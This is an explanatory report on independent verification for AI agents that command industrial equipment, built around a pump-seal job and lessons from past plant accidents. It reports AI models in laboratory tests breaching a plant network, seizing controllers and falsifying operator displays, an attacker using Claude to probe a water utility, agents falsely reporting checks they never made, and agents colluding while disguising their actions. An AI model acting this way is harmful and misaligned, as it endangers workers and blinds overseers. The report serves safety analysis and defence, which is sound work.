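# Independent verification requirements for AI agents acting on industrial control systems

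## AI agents, industrial control systems and independent verification

Industrial control systems are the computers, networks and devices that run equipment such as pumps, valves, furnaces and switchgear. Engineers also call them operational technology (OT) to distinguish them from office computing. Some companies began connecting AI agents to these systems in 2025 and 2026. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose actions and carries them out through tools, which in a plant can include commands to equipment.

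People also work on this equipment by hand. A fitter changing a pump seal or an electrician working inside a motor panel needs the machine to stay de-energized for the whole job. Plants have long avoided relying on the control system alone for this, so they use written permits, padlocks and electrical tests at the place of work. These protections predate AI agents, and few of the rules behind them mention AI. How well they would protect workers if an agent sent a start command depends on details such as which part of the circuit the lock holds open and whose readings a check relies on.

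### From the agent to the motor and back

In this example, pump P-101 feeds a storage tank. A programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and switches equipment, starts and stops the pump's 480-volt motor. An agent's job is to keep the tank from running low.

The agent controls the motor indirectly, by calling a tool. The tool is ordinary software that passes a request such as "start P-101" to the supervisory system, the servers and screens through which operators watch and run the plant. The supervisory system checks that the account behind the request has permission to write to that point, then changes a value, often a single bit, in the memory of the programmable logic controller (PLC). Many times a second, the PLC reads its inputs, runs its program and updates its outputs. On its next pass, it finds the start bit set and checks conditions that a programmer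 wrote in advance, such as that the pump is in automatic mode and has no active fault. If the conditions are met, it switches on an output.

That output carries a control current too small to drive a pump. The current energises a coil in the motor starter, an electrically operated switch that is usually in a steel cabinet some distance from the pump. The coil pulls in an armature, which closes three power contacts and connects the motor to 480 volts. The starter normally has a hand-operated disconnect switch upstream. When that switch is open, the PLC can still turn its output on, but the motor has no power.

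Telemetry, the readings and status signals that the plant sends to the control system, travels the other way. The starter's armature also closes a small auxiliary contact, which the PLC registers as "running". A flow meter on the discharge pipe and a level transmitter on the tank send their own signals to the PLC. The supervisory system collects, displays and stores all these values, and the agent's tools read them from there. All the agent's information about P-101 therefore comes through the same PLC and supervisory system that carried its command.

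Engineers often describe this stack with the Purdue model, which sorts devices and networks into levels. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, uses a version of this model. Level 0 holds field devices such as the flow meter and the starter, and Level 1 holds local controllers such as the PLC. Level 2 is the supervisory system for one process, Level 3 covers the whole site, and Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. The guidance places predictive machine-learning models mostly at Levels 0 to 3 and large language models mostly at Levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. A language-model agent that starts pumps spans all these levels, and the example uses the guidance lists for them do not include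 an agent starting a motor.

### Permits, locks, tests and the grades of evidence

A permit to work is a formal record that authorises named people to do a stated job on stated equipment under stated precautions. Control room staff also use it to know when somebody is working on equipment such as P-101.

A lock holds the disconnect switch, or another device that physically blocks the energy, in the safe position while people work.

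An absence-of-voltage test is a measurement at the place of work that shows the conductors are not live. The electrician takes it with a tester that he or she has proved to work.

All three are based on the assumption that the control system may be wrong. An output can stick on, a screen can show the wrong pump, and an operator who has not heard about the job can press start. A mistaken command from an agent is another error of this kind, so protections designed for human error and failed relays are relevant to agents too.

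Independent verification is a check of equipment state by a person or system that does not rely on the work, readings or conclusions of whoever set that state. If an agent stops P-101 and then reads "stopped" from the supervisory system, the check is not independent, because the reading comes from the same PLC that carried out the stop. A second agent, even one from another company and built on another model, adds little if it reads the same value. An electrician who measures at the motor terminals does meet the definition, and so could an instrument with its own sensor and wiring. Engineers call one fault that defeats two or more protections at once a common-cause failure, and a PLC that feeds both the actor and the checker is an obvious possible source.

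Evidence about the state of equipment comes in four grades. The table illustrates them using a check that P-101 is off.

| Grade of evidence | What it looks like for P-101 | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Command sent | The log shows a "stop" written to the PLC | The PLC did not receive it, or its program overrode it |
| Device feedback | The starter's auxiliary contact reads open | A power contact has welded shut, or the signal wire has broken |
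| Process response | Flow in the discharge pipe falls to zero | The pump is running against a closed valve, or the flow meter has failed |
| Local test | An electrician finds no voltage at the motor terminals | The tester is faulty, or this is the wrong motor |

An agent can collect the first three by itself, and they are good evidence for running a plant. If the flow rises after a start command, for example, the pump is very probably running. But these three are much weaker evidence that a person can safely touch the machine, partly because they all pass through the PLC. A fault in the PLC, or an intruder who controls it, can falsify all three together.

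The other reason is that, even when every reading is true, telemetry often cannot distinguish a pump that someone has isolated from one that has merely stopped. Isolation means physically separating equipment from every source of energy or hazardous material, but in both cases the auxiliary contact is open and the flow is zero. Some plants wire a position switch on the disconnect back to the PLC, which helps, but that signal is also device feedback and can fail in the same ways. A local test is better evidence of whether the conductors are dead at the moment of the test, but a lock is needed to keep them dead afterwards.

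### What plants allow AI to do

How much independent verification matters in practice depends on how many agents can send commands. The published figures mostly concern AI in general and don't show how many systems only read data and advise, can make limited changes, or control equipment directly.

The clearest description of read-only advice is in *Agentic AI in OT* (Krans and Idzikowski, 2026), written by two engineers at ACS, a firm that designs and builds industrial control systems. They put most industrial deployments in the earliest phase, in which agents monitor conditions and flag anomalies for people to review. In their example, an agent notices that a machine's failures correlate more closely with its number of operating cycles than with calendar time, and recommends changing the maintenance schedule to match. An operator then reviews the evidence and decides. They regard an agent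 that rewrites control logic in real time as a longer-term prospect. This is informed opinion without supporting data, though data-centre operators also express caution about AI control.

The best operator survey covers data centres, whose cooling and power systems use many of the same pumps, valves and switchgear as industrial plants. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) asked owners and operators which operational decisions they would allow AI to make if it were adequately trained on historical data. Of 613 respondents, 71% would let it analyse sensor data or prioritise alarms, and 65% would let it handle predictive maintenance. Only 31% would let it control equipment, for instance by choosing cooling setpoints within pre-defined ranges, down from 35% a year earlier. The share was 16% for automated configuration changes to mechanical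 and electrical equipment, up from 14%, and 9% would allow AI no role.

The question asked about willingness and did not specify a type of AI, so the answers cannot show how many sites have an agent connected. Dubie (2026) reports in *Most corporate IT is off premises. Data center costs, staffing remain difficult* that Uptime analyst Jacquie Davis read the answers as a sign that many operators are a long way from giving control tasks to AI.

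Setpoint changes within permitted limits are less safe for maintenance workers than they sound. A setpoint is a target value. When the AI writes a new one, the PLC rejects it if it falls outside the permitted range; otherwise, the PLC's existing program does whatever is needed to reach it. The limits protect the process from extreme values, but they do not prevent machinery from starting. If an agent raises the target level in the tank from 60% to 70%, well within the permitted range, the PLC may start P-101 even though nobody has sent a start command.

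The most direct figures on how much AI can write to control systems today come from a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation. *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (Markovic, 2026) reports that 37% of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for OT automation, production optimisation or process control. Of the AI deployments already in operation, 26% could send data or commands into the control system, usually through the cloud. Respondents were unsure whether another 26% could do so, which means they could rule it out for at most about half.

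The uncertainty has an organisational cause. A typical system combines an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor's equipment. According to Markovic, the SANS report found that no single party documents whether the combined system can send commands.

These numbers call for caution because they cover all kinds of AI, the 37% includes pilots, and "data or commands" includes much that would never move a machine. A security vendor was also involved in publicizing the survey. *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (Hoffman and Wiseman, 2026), the webcast that announced the results, paired the SANS author with a product-marketing director from OPSWAT. Still, a vendor's interest in alarming figures does not obviously explain why so many respondents would answer "unsure". That answer may be the most troublesome one for maintenance, since staff who do not know whether their site's AI can write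 to the control system cannot list it among the things that might start a pump.

AI agents already control some industrial processes directly. In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese maker of control systems, announced that AI agents were running the core of the acid gas removal unit at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator of the plant and assessed their reliability. It then connected them to the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions would still apply, and extended the agents' control in three phases. It reported 10% to 15% less use of steam and amine (the solvent that absorbs the acid gas), about 5% less use of power, and far less manual intervention by operators. These are the vendor's own initial results, reported while the detailed evaluation was still under way.

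Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* (2025) reports that the agents use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the best score. Such a controller generally works with a set of outputs that its designers fixed in advance. An agent built on a language model can use any tool its account can reach, so it is harder to list the machines it might start.

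There is less evidence beyond Fadhili. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) says that early adopters are moving AI into the control loop and that some are exploring agents in mining and in battery, solar and wind farms. Lee runs Dragos, which sells OT security, and gives no adoption figures. In *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, Townsend (2026) reports that agents in a Booz Allen laboratory moved physical equipment within minutes, so technical ability, at least, is not the obstacle.

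AI agents can also reach control systems through unofficial use, which a survey of official deployments would miss. Krans and Idzikowski say that engineers and operators are already trying out AI tools on their own, often without clear rules on how those tools may interact with critical systems. Cyolo, which sells access-control products, acknowledges in its blog post *AI Agents in OT* (2026) that most plants have not formally deployed agents in OT, but points out that an agent on an engineer's laptop may be able to act within that engineer's logged-in session. Cyolo's examples are hypothetical, but the mechanism requires nothing unusual. If the engineer can start P-101 from the laptop, software acting through the same session may be able to start it too, and the supervisory system's log would probably show the engineer's name.

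### The job on P-101

A fitter is replacing the seal on pump P-101. The coupling guard between the motor and pump is off, and the fitter's hands are close to the shaft. The control room display shows the pump as stopped, in automatic mode, with no fault.

A plant has given an AI agent direct control of the pumps that feed a tank. The level reading has been falling for some minutes, and the agent chooses to start pump P-101.

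## Incidents and tests involving automatic control and AI agents

The agent's decision to start P-101 rests on a level reading and a status display, and either could be wrong or incomplete. People and automatic controllers acted on bad information long before AI agents existed, and official investigators documented two of the resulting accidents in detail. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators trusted a lamp that showed the command sent to a valve, not the valve's actual position. In the Merrimack Valley in 2018, pressure regulators on a gas system responded to the pressure in a pipe that a crew had just taken out of service. The record for AI agents is much shorter and consists mostly of laboratory tests and one well-documented intrusion.

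### Three Mile Island

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island was a nuclear power plant near Middletown, Pennsylvania. Water under high pressure cooled its reactor. If the pressure rose too far, a relief valve opened to lower it. If the relief valve failed, operators could close a second valve on the same path, called the block valve.

Shortly after 4:00 a.m. on March 28, 1979, several water pumps stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The pressure rose and the relief valve opened, as designed. When the pressure dropped, the control system sent a signal to close the valve, but the valve stuck open and cooling water kept escaping. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the indicator light in the control room showed only that the signal had been sent. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

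The emergency cooling pumps then came on automatically. The operators, trained to hold a specified water level in one part of the system, worried that the plant was filling with water. They cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons per minute to less than 100 while the reactor was losing water. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods and suffered severe damage. The commission concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the emergency flow alone.

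*The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account on a campaign group's website, reports that the leak lasted 2 hours and 22 minutes. It says the reactor's cooling system lost about 32,000 gallons, over a third of its capacity, in the first 100 minutes.

The accident killed nobody. The commission estimated that the metal cladding failed on around 90% of the fuel rods, but the buildings held nearly all of the radioactive iodine. People living within 50 miles received a collective dose (the sum of individual doses) of about 2,000 person-rems, less than 1% of their annual dose from natural sources. The commission expected the accident to cost between $1 billion and $1.86 billion if the owners could repair the plant, but Unit 2 never ran again.

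The lamp was meant as a safety improvement. According to the President's Commission, the plant had installed it after the relief valve stuck open a year earlier. In the grades of evidence used for P-101, the lamp was only a record of a command sent, but it was placed where operators expected feedback from the device. It may have been worse than no lamp, because operators without one would have had a reason to check elsewhere.

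A position sensor on the valve itself would have exposed the error. An operator could also have exposed it by closing the block valve and watching whether the pressure stopped falling. This needed no new equipment and would also have stopped the leak. However, the plant's emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve did not state that cooling water would keep escaping until somebody closed the block valve.

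Other signs of the leak reached the control room, but the operators did not heed them. More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and the operators could not silence the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and the printer that logged the alarms ran more than two hours behind.

The water-level reading is more instructive than the alarms because the operators did pay attention to it, and doing so made things worse. In such a system, the level can look normal in one part while water is escaping from another. A second reading is a useful check only if it would differ between the two situations being distinguished. Zero flow at P-101 does not verify isolation, because the flow can be zero whether or not P-101 is isolated.

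### Merrimack Valley

Mechanical regulators caused the explosions in the Merrimack Valley while working as designed, and no computer gave a wrong command.

Columbia Gas of Massachusetts supplied Lawrence, Andover and North Andover through a low-pressure network that dated from the early 1900s. Gas entered homes at about the same pressure as in the street, roughly 0.5 pounds per square inch (psi), so houses had no regulators. They relied on 14 regulator stations to reduce the supply from about 75 psi.

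Each station contained two regulators in series, one to control the pressure and one as a backup. A small pipe called a sensing line connected each regulator to the main. When the pressure in the main fell below its target, the regulator opened further to let in more gas, then closed again once the pressure recovered.

In 2016 the company began replacing a cast-iron main with a plastic one. For a time the Winthrop Avenue station fed gas into both mains, but its sensing lines still ran to the cast-iron one. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019), traces the accident to those lines.

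On September 13, 2018, a crew about half a mile away closed the valves on a bypass pipe between the two mains and cut the pipe, which took the cast-iron main out of service. Pressure in that main began to fall. The regulators, which were sensing that pressure, opened to compensate, but the extra gas went only into the plastic main. The pressure reading kept falling, so the regulators kept opening until they were fully open.

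| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 3:57 p.m. | The monitoring centre in Columbus, Ohio, records a sudden rise in pressure |
| 4:04 to 4:05 | High-pressure alarms sound for two monitoring points |
| 4:06 | The controller in Ohio, who can see pressures but cannot operate any valve, phones the on-call technician |
| 4:11 | The Lawrence fire department receives its first notification |
| 4:16 | The technician reports smoke and explosions in the distance |
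| 4:30 | A technician at Winthrop Avenue hears gas rushing through the regulators and shuts them off |
| 5:19 | A supervisor measures 2.5 psi at a house near the work site, about five times the normal pressure |
| 7:24 | Crews finish closing the valves that shut down the network |

An 18-year-old man died when a house exploded and its chimney fell on the vehicle he was sitting in. Another 22 people, including three firefighters, went to hospital. The fires and explosions damaged 131 structures, and the authorities asked more than 50,000 residents to leave.

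The backup regulator gave no protection because it sensed pressure in the same out-of-service pipe as the first, a common-cause failure. Federal regulations required a design in which no single incident, "such as an explosion in a vault or damage by a vehicle", could disable both the regulator and its backup. The industry's own code added that damage to one sensing line must not disable both. Winthrop Avenue had two regulators and two sensing lines, and the NTSB found that it met both sets of requirements. Those requirements were written with physical damage in mind, but nothing broke in this incident. Both lines accurately measured the pressure in a pipe that was no longer in use.

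The human checks had a similar weakness. Staff signed reviews of the construction plan in March 2016 and January 2017, and signed the second again in December 2017. The work package they reviewed did not mention sensing lines, and senior engineers told investigators that they had not examined it step by step. The technicians who maintained the regulator stations would probably have noticed the omission, but their signature was optional and nobody obtained it.

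Some people did know that the lines had to be moved. In October 2016 a construction leader emailed the technicians' department that the crew would "eventually" move them, and a contract inspector later swore that he and the construction leader had also discussed it. Investigators found no evidence that anyone issued a work order for the move.

The crew checked the pressure, but too early to catch the mistake. They told a supervisor that they had confirmed normal pressure throughout the network before removing the bypass. That reading was probably correct, but it described the network before the change. Their gauge on the plastic main later rose above the expected value, but by then they had cut the pipe and were half a mile from the regulators.

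A technician at the Winthrop Avenue station, with one gauge on the live main and another on the sensing lines, could have seen the two pressures diverge and shut the station by hand. Two people, one of them still with the company, told investigators that technicians used to stand by like this during such work. NiSource, the parent company, denied that any such policy or practice had existed. Its written rule, from 2015, required a technician to stand by only when digging within 25 feet of a station put the station's sensing lines at risk. The crew was working more than 2,000 feet away, so the rule did not require one.

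The same failure had occurred in El Paso, Texas, in 1977, when a gas company isolated a section of cast-iron main that contained the sensing lines and the regulators opened. Overpressurized gas reached more than 750 customers' service lines, but the company corrected the problem before anybody died. After the Merrimack Valley explosions, the NTSB recommended that the federal pipeline regulator ensure that low-pressure networks are protected against a single operator error or equipment failure. The rebuilt network carries gas at high pressure and has a pressure regulator at every customer's meter, so one mistake at a station is very unlikely to overpressurize thousands of homes.

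A similar fault could explain the falling level reading in the tank that P-101 feeds. Suppose a technician isolates the level transmitter and drains it for calibration. The reading drops while the tank is still full, and an agent tasked with keeping the tank from running low starts the pump. When the reading doesn't rise as expected, the agent may start a second pump as well. This can happen even if the agent reasons correctly.

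### The Booz Allen laboratory tests

The best public evidence of what AI agents can do to plant equipment comes from tests that the US consulting firm Booz Allen reported in October 2026. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) says the firm built an isolated copy of a manufacturing plant's systems in Chantilly, Virginia. The testbed had hundreds of office and industrial devices, including real controllers, a supervisory system, a motor drive, sensors and a robotic arm. Engineers arranged them in the layered network zones of a working factory.

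The testers told the AI models which parts of the network were in bounds but provided no engineering documents, code or guidance on industrial equipment. The models achieved all eight attack objectives that the testers set. In the last test, a model found the robotic arm, gained administrative control of it and moved it.

In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to go from breaching the outer perimeter to acting inside the control zone. This is the time it took to reach the control network, not to move the arm. Many maintenance jobs last much longer, which is another reason a test at the start of a job cannot replace a lock.

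In another test, a model found that a single gateway in the supervisory system had live connections to 14 industrial devices, including every programmable controller it had identified. It recognised that it could command those controllers and falsify the operators' displays at the same time. It also took over the control-room screens, so an operator could not have relied on them to confirm, for example, that a motor had stopped.

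Firewalls and other defences slowed the models down or flagged unusual activity. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and in one run a local setting blocked a remote motor start. Pogorelec adds that the models often got past obstacles by switching methods or finding another route.

The blocked motor start is the detail closest to the fitter's situation, but its value depends on whether a physical switch or a software setting blocked the start. A selector switch on the front of a motor drive stays where a person leaves it. A "local only" option in the drive's software also blocks remote starts, but somebody with administrative access can change it over the network. The two can look identical from the control room.

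The tests measured capability and cannot show how often an ordinary plant agent, working unsupervised, would take an action it shouldn't. Booz Allen directed the models to attack, whereas an agent that manages tank levels has no such instruction. The rules also required the models to wait for human approval before any physical action.

The sample is also small. All eight attempts succeeded, but even if they had been independent repeats of one task, the true success rate could be as low as about 69% at the 95% confidence level. They were different tasks on one network, so even that figure does not apply to other plants. Booz Allen also sells cybersecurity services, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results.

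For maintenance, though, I would give more weight to the models' starting point than to their success rate. The models had to break in to reach the control zone, but a plant's own agent already has an account with permission to start pumps. It can start P-101 at the wrong moment without any of the skills the models needed to get in.

### The Monterrey water utility

Outside the laboratory, the best-documented case is an intrusion at the municipal water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico, part of a campaign against several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. The security firm Gambit Security recovered the attacker's materials and asked Dragos to help analyse those that concerned the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 of these items, mostly malicious scripts written by AI models.

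The unidentified attacker used two commercial AI products, Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data. The attacker compromised the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to survey it. Claude found a server that linked the office network to the industrial one and recognised it as a possible way into the utility's control systems. The attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment and no real knowledge of it.

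Claude then tried to log in to that server, but every attempt failed. Dragos saw no further evidence that the attacker breached the industrial network. On this evidence, the attacker never reached the controllers, pumps or valves, and no equipment moved.

Dragos found no new techniques against industrial systems, and it does not currently see attackers using AI to disrupt infrastructure autonomously. The AI mainly added speed. It did work in hours that would normally take days or weeks, and it identified the industrial link within hours of entering the office network. Dragos sells industrial network monitoring and recommends it in the same article, so it had little to gain from playing down the AI's abilities.

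Passwords probably explain part of the contrast with Booz Allen's results. The laboratory models relied heavily on default passwords, while the guesses at the login page in Monterrey failed, through either good luck or good practice on the utility's part. That offers little reassurance about maintenance, where a password won't stop an agent whose owner has given it the password.

### Agents in ordinary operation

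There is much less public evidence about agents that are trying to run equipment properly. The results Yokogawa announced for the Fadhili gas plant do not give the rate of mistaken commands. Few comparable error rates are publicly available for language-model agents on working plant equipment.

An AI agent might have little information about the people near the machine it acts on. For example, *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an agent that responds to intrusions on industrial networks. Its developers trained it on 14 days of network traffic. It uses six counts of data packets to decide whether to reboot a live industrial process.

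The purpose is defensive, and a reboot may well be the right response to an intrusion. But packet counts do not show whether somebody has removed a guard or has a hand in the machine, so more training on the same six numbers would not help. If a reboot restarts equipment, it endangers a fitter as much as a hostile command would.

Agents also report on their own work, and those reports can be false. An agent might write "P-101 stopped and confirmed" after sending the stop command without ever reading the running signal. It might also have tried to read the signal, received an error and assumed that P-101 had stopped. The risk to the fitter is the same whether the agent was careless or deceptive. Like the lamp at Three Mile Island, the report reflects the command sent rather than the equipment's actual state, but an agent can also describe in convincing detail a check it never completed.

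No established figure exists for how often agents report plant checks that they did not perform. Measuring this would require two records that the agent cannot alter. A log on a separate server would show whether the agent took the reading, and readings from an instrument at the equipment would show whether the agent's conclusion was right.

If a site asks an agent for 20 confirmations a day and one in 1,000 is false, the site will receive about seven false confirmations a year. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below one in 1,000, the site would need to check about 3,000 confirmations and find no false ones. At a rate of one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no false confirmations in *n* reports is 0.999 to the power *n*, which drops below 5% when *n* is about 3,000. Collecting that many at 20 a day would take five months, and a new version of the model would need a new test.

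Using a second agent to check the first requires the two to be actually separate. In August 2026, the evaluator METR found that supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated with one another. Croxton (2026) reports in *July's breakout at OpenAI was far more complex than initially realized* that hundreds of agents collaborated and disguised their actions.

### Injuries and gaps in the record

There appears to be no public record of an AI agent's command injuring a worker. This is at most weak evidence of safety, because few agents control equipment directly and nobody knows how many maintenance jobs have taken place where an agent could operate the equipment. Existing reporting systems would also miss many relevant cases.

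Some systems for tracking incidents depend on the press. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, maintains a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on the Monterrey case, *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026), consists of an AI-generated summary and a classification based on a news article. No equipment moved in that case, but the monitor could pick it up because security firms had published their findings. If P-101 started unexpectedly and the fitter pulled away in time, the plant might tell nobody outside, and the monitor would have no article to classify.

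An injury would be harder to hide, but the injury report might say only that a pump started during maintenance, not where the command came from. If an agent had changed the target level and the pump started as a result, the PLC's log would show a normal automatic start. If the agent had used an engineer's session, its commands would probably be recorded under the engineer's name. Investigators would have to know that an agent was connected before they thought to look for its command.

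Many sites could not carry out that investigation. Lee writes that too many organisations cannot establish what happened in an industrial incident, or when or why, because they monitor only office systems or have invested too little in monitoring industrial ones. He expects AI to make this worse by adding automated decisions to plants that already lack records. He also reports that organisations that comprehensively monitored their industrial networks detected and contained ransomware in an average of five days, compared with 42 days across the industry. Ransomware is usually obvious to its victims, but a single mistaken start command can go unnoticed for weeks, by which time the plant may no longer have the data to explain it.

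Both of the older accidents were preceded by near misses that could have served as warnings. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island's, and operators also interfered with the emergency cooling. The consequences were minor because the plant was running at only 9% power and somebody closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer warned in a memorandum that the same event at full power could damage the fuel. An official at the nuclear regulator and an engineer at another utility also identified the danger. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that none of these warnings reached the utilities before the accident.

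NiSource had earlier warnings from its own networks. The NTSB lists four previous cases of excessive pressure there over 15 years, none of which the board had investigated, and one near miss. The near miss happened in Frankfort, Kentucky, in 2014, when a crew digging beside a regulator station narrowly avoided hitting a one-inch pipe. The crew did not know what the pipe was for and called the company's technicians, who explained that it was a sensing line and what would have happened if the crew had broken it.

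## Permit to work

Some staff in the Merrimack Valley knew that the sensing lines had to be moved, but the crew's work package did not mention them. A permit to work is the usual way to prevent such omissions, because both the people who run the equipment and the people who repair it have to sign it. A permit does not physically block a command, so it protects against an agent's mistake only if the agent, or somebody supervising it, reads the permit and acts on it.

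### From request to cancellation

The standard British reference is *Guidance on permit-to-work systems* (HSG250, 2005) from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. The guidance is not law. HSE wrote it for the petroleum, chemical and allied industries, mainly with paper forms in mind.

To get the seal on P-101 replaced, a maintenance planner first requests a permit. The planner identifies the pump by its tag number and location, and describes the job narrowly so that the permit to replace the seal does not also cover work on the motor. The planner and an operator who knows the area then work out the hazards. The shaft could turn, the casing could hold liquid under pressure, and the tank could drain backwards through the pump.

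Next they list the isolations: the motor's disconnect switch, the valves on either side of the pump, and a drain that somebody must open to show the casing is empty. They take these from the piping and instrumentation diagram (P&ID), which shows how every pipe, valve and instrument connects. An operator or electrician then goes out and makes the isolations.

Job titles vary between companies, but in a typical scheme based on HSG250, an issuing authority from operations gives out the permit and a performing authority, who leads the work party, accepts it.

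| Step | Who signs | What the signature asserts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolation | The person who made it | The listed switches and valves are in the listed positions |
| Issue | Issuing authority | The isolations are in place, and so are all precautions that can be taken before work starts |
| Acceptance | Performing authority | He or she understands the job, hazards and precautions, and has explained them to the work party |
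| Shift handover | Issuing authority and the new work leader | The plant is still safe to work on, and the new crew knows the hazards and precautions |
| Suspension | Both authorities | Work has stopped, and the permit records the state of the equipment |
| Hand-back | Performing authority, then issuing authority | The work is finished, and the plant is ready for testing |
| Cancellation | Issuing authority | The equipment has passed its tests and is back with operations |

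Suspension is the easiest of these to misread. A crew that stops because a part has not arrived or the shift has ended may leave a pump unattended and in pieces. HSG250 therefore treats a suspended permit as live until somebody cancels it.

The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an American industry body, similarly recommends that whoever authorises a permit inspect the site with the workers. It also recommends that each permit give the exact location of the job and contain unambiguous hold points, steps at which work must stop until somebody has checked something. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, sets out this advice in *Fatal Hydrogen Sulfide Release at PEMEX Deer Park Refinery* (2026) because the refinery had not followed it.

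### Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* describes two pumps, A and B, on the platform's lower deck. They sent condensate, a light liquid separated from the gas, into the oil pipeline to shore. Pump A had its own relief valve.

On 6 July 1988, pump A was out of service for maintenance under one permit. Under another, contractors had removed its relief valve for testing. They had not put the valve back by the end of the day shift, and metal plates called blind flanges covered the open pipe ends. According to the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), the two permits did not refer to each other, and staff had probably filed them in different places.

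Later that evening pump B failed. Production could not continue without at least one of the pumps, so the night shift restarted pump A. The control room staff knew about the pump repair but not about the missing valve. The valve belonged on a different level of the platform, so a person standing at the pump would not have noticed that it was missing. Soon after the restart, vapour leaked from the blind flanges and ignited.

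The first explosion came at about 22:00. Oil fed the fires at first, then gas from the connected pipelines. According to BTW Media, 61 of the 226 people on board survived, and two rescuers from a standby vessel also died.

Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, reached his conclusion about the leak on the balance of probabilities. He believed that night staff had tried to restart a pump without knowing that a safety valve had been removed, an MP told the House of Commons (Hansard, 1990). He also criticized the operator, Occidental, for not training people well enough to make the permit system effective (Oil & Gas Journal, 1990).

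Signatures on the platform's permits had also become unreliable evidence that staff had checked the work. IChemE reports that forms often lacked signatures or gas test results, and that operations staff often suspended or closed permits without inspecting the job.

Even if both permits had been accurate, the night shift could have made the same mistake, because reading one would not have led them to the other. They needed a list of every uncancelled permit for pump A and anything connected to it. An agent trying to start P-101 is in much the same position. It needs a pump, it can see only part of the record, and nothing in that part gives it a reason to stop.

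### PEMEX Deer Park

Workers at the PEMEX refinery in Deer Park, Texas, opened the wrong equipment even though the paperwork identified the right equipment. The refinery's Amine Unit separates out hydrogen sulfide, a gas that can kill almost instantly at concentrations above 1,000 parts per million. The unit has two identical sets of equipment, ARU6 and ARU7. In October 2024, the refinery had emptied ARU6 for maintenance and locked its valves, while ARU7 was running. In one place their pipes ran 5 feet apart, and neither had a label.

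On October 10, a crew from the contractor Repcon had to remove 15 blinds from ARU6. A blind is a metal plate that blocks a pipe at a flange, a bolted joint. At 8:18 a.m. an operator issued one permit for all 15. The refinery's procedure required separate permits for jobs with different hazards, and the last two blinds were on piping that normally carried hydrogen sulfide. The permit included the words "Ops present for each break", meaning that an operator should be there each time the crew opened a pipe.

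The operator walked the site with the foreman and crew and showed them that the piping at the first 13 blinds held no pressure. He did not check the last two because he expected to be there when the crew reached them. He watched the crew finish 12 blinds, left to do other work, and went home after briefing his replacement at about 3:30 p.m. The foreman thought that the instruction applied only to the first break of the day and that he had verbal permission to carry on.

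One of the last two was Blind 407. Operators had hung its tag on a railing above the pipe because the pipe was hard to reach, and the workers did not see the tag. The drawing showed Blind 407 on a pipe that was not connected to anything. The workers looked instead for red flange-locking devices, which marked blinds in the neighbouring Sulfur Unit. They had spent at least ten days there, and for the last four everything had been empty and isolated. They thought the Amine Unit was part of the same shutdown. They found a locking device on the ARU7 flange and began to remove the bolts.

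The two men were breathing supplied air and had taken off their gas detectors, as refinery policy allowed, so they did not notice the first leak. At 4:23 p.m. the flange burst open. One of them died about 30 feet away while trying to escape. The gas drifted into the Sulfur Unit, where another contractor, about 250 feet from the leak, also died. Responders took almost an hour to stop the release.

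ARU6 was properly isolated, but the workers opened a different pipe. The CSB attributed the accident mainly to the lack of an effective way to identify the equipment before the work began. It also found that a separate permit for the last two blinds would have prompted another joint inspection, and that an operator would then probably have been there to point out the right flange.

The permit also had a ticked box indicating that somebody had reviewed conflicting work nearby, but nobody had filled in the form that this review required. One operator told investigators that the box "probably gets checked a lot without people even thinking about it".

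The refinery already had a better method for cutting pipes, in which an operator and a worker both signed tape on the pipe exactly where it would be cut. After the accident, it adopted a similar rule for blinds. The tag must hang on the blind itself, and the worker who will open the flange must sign it.

The CSB describes two similar accidents from 2025. At PBF Energy's refinery in Martinez, California, contractors who did not know the site's tagging system opened the wrong flange and started a fire that lasted three days. At Olin's plant in Freeport, Texas, the permit named the correct rupture disc, a safety device that bursts under excessive pressure, but operations staff had isolated, emptied and tagged an identical disc on another line. Workers followed the permit, opened the live line and released about 8,000 pounds of chlorine.

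### What AI can do with permits

A language model can draft a permit from the work order, the site's rules and earlier permits for the same equipment. It can also look for unlisted hazards, check the isolation list against the drawing, and compare the job with others under way.

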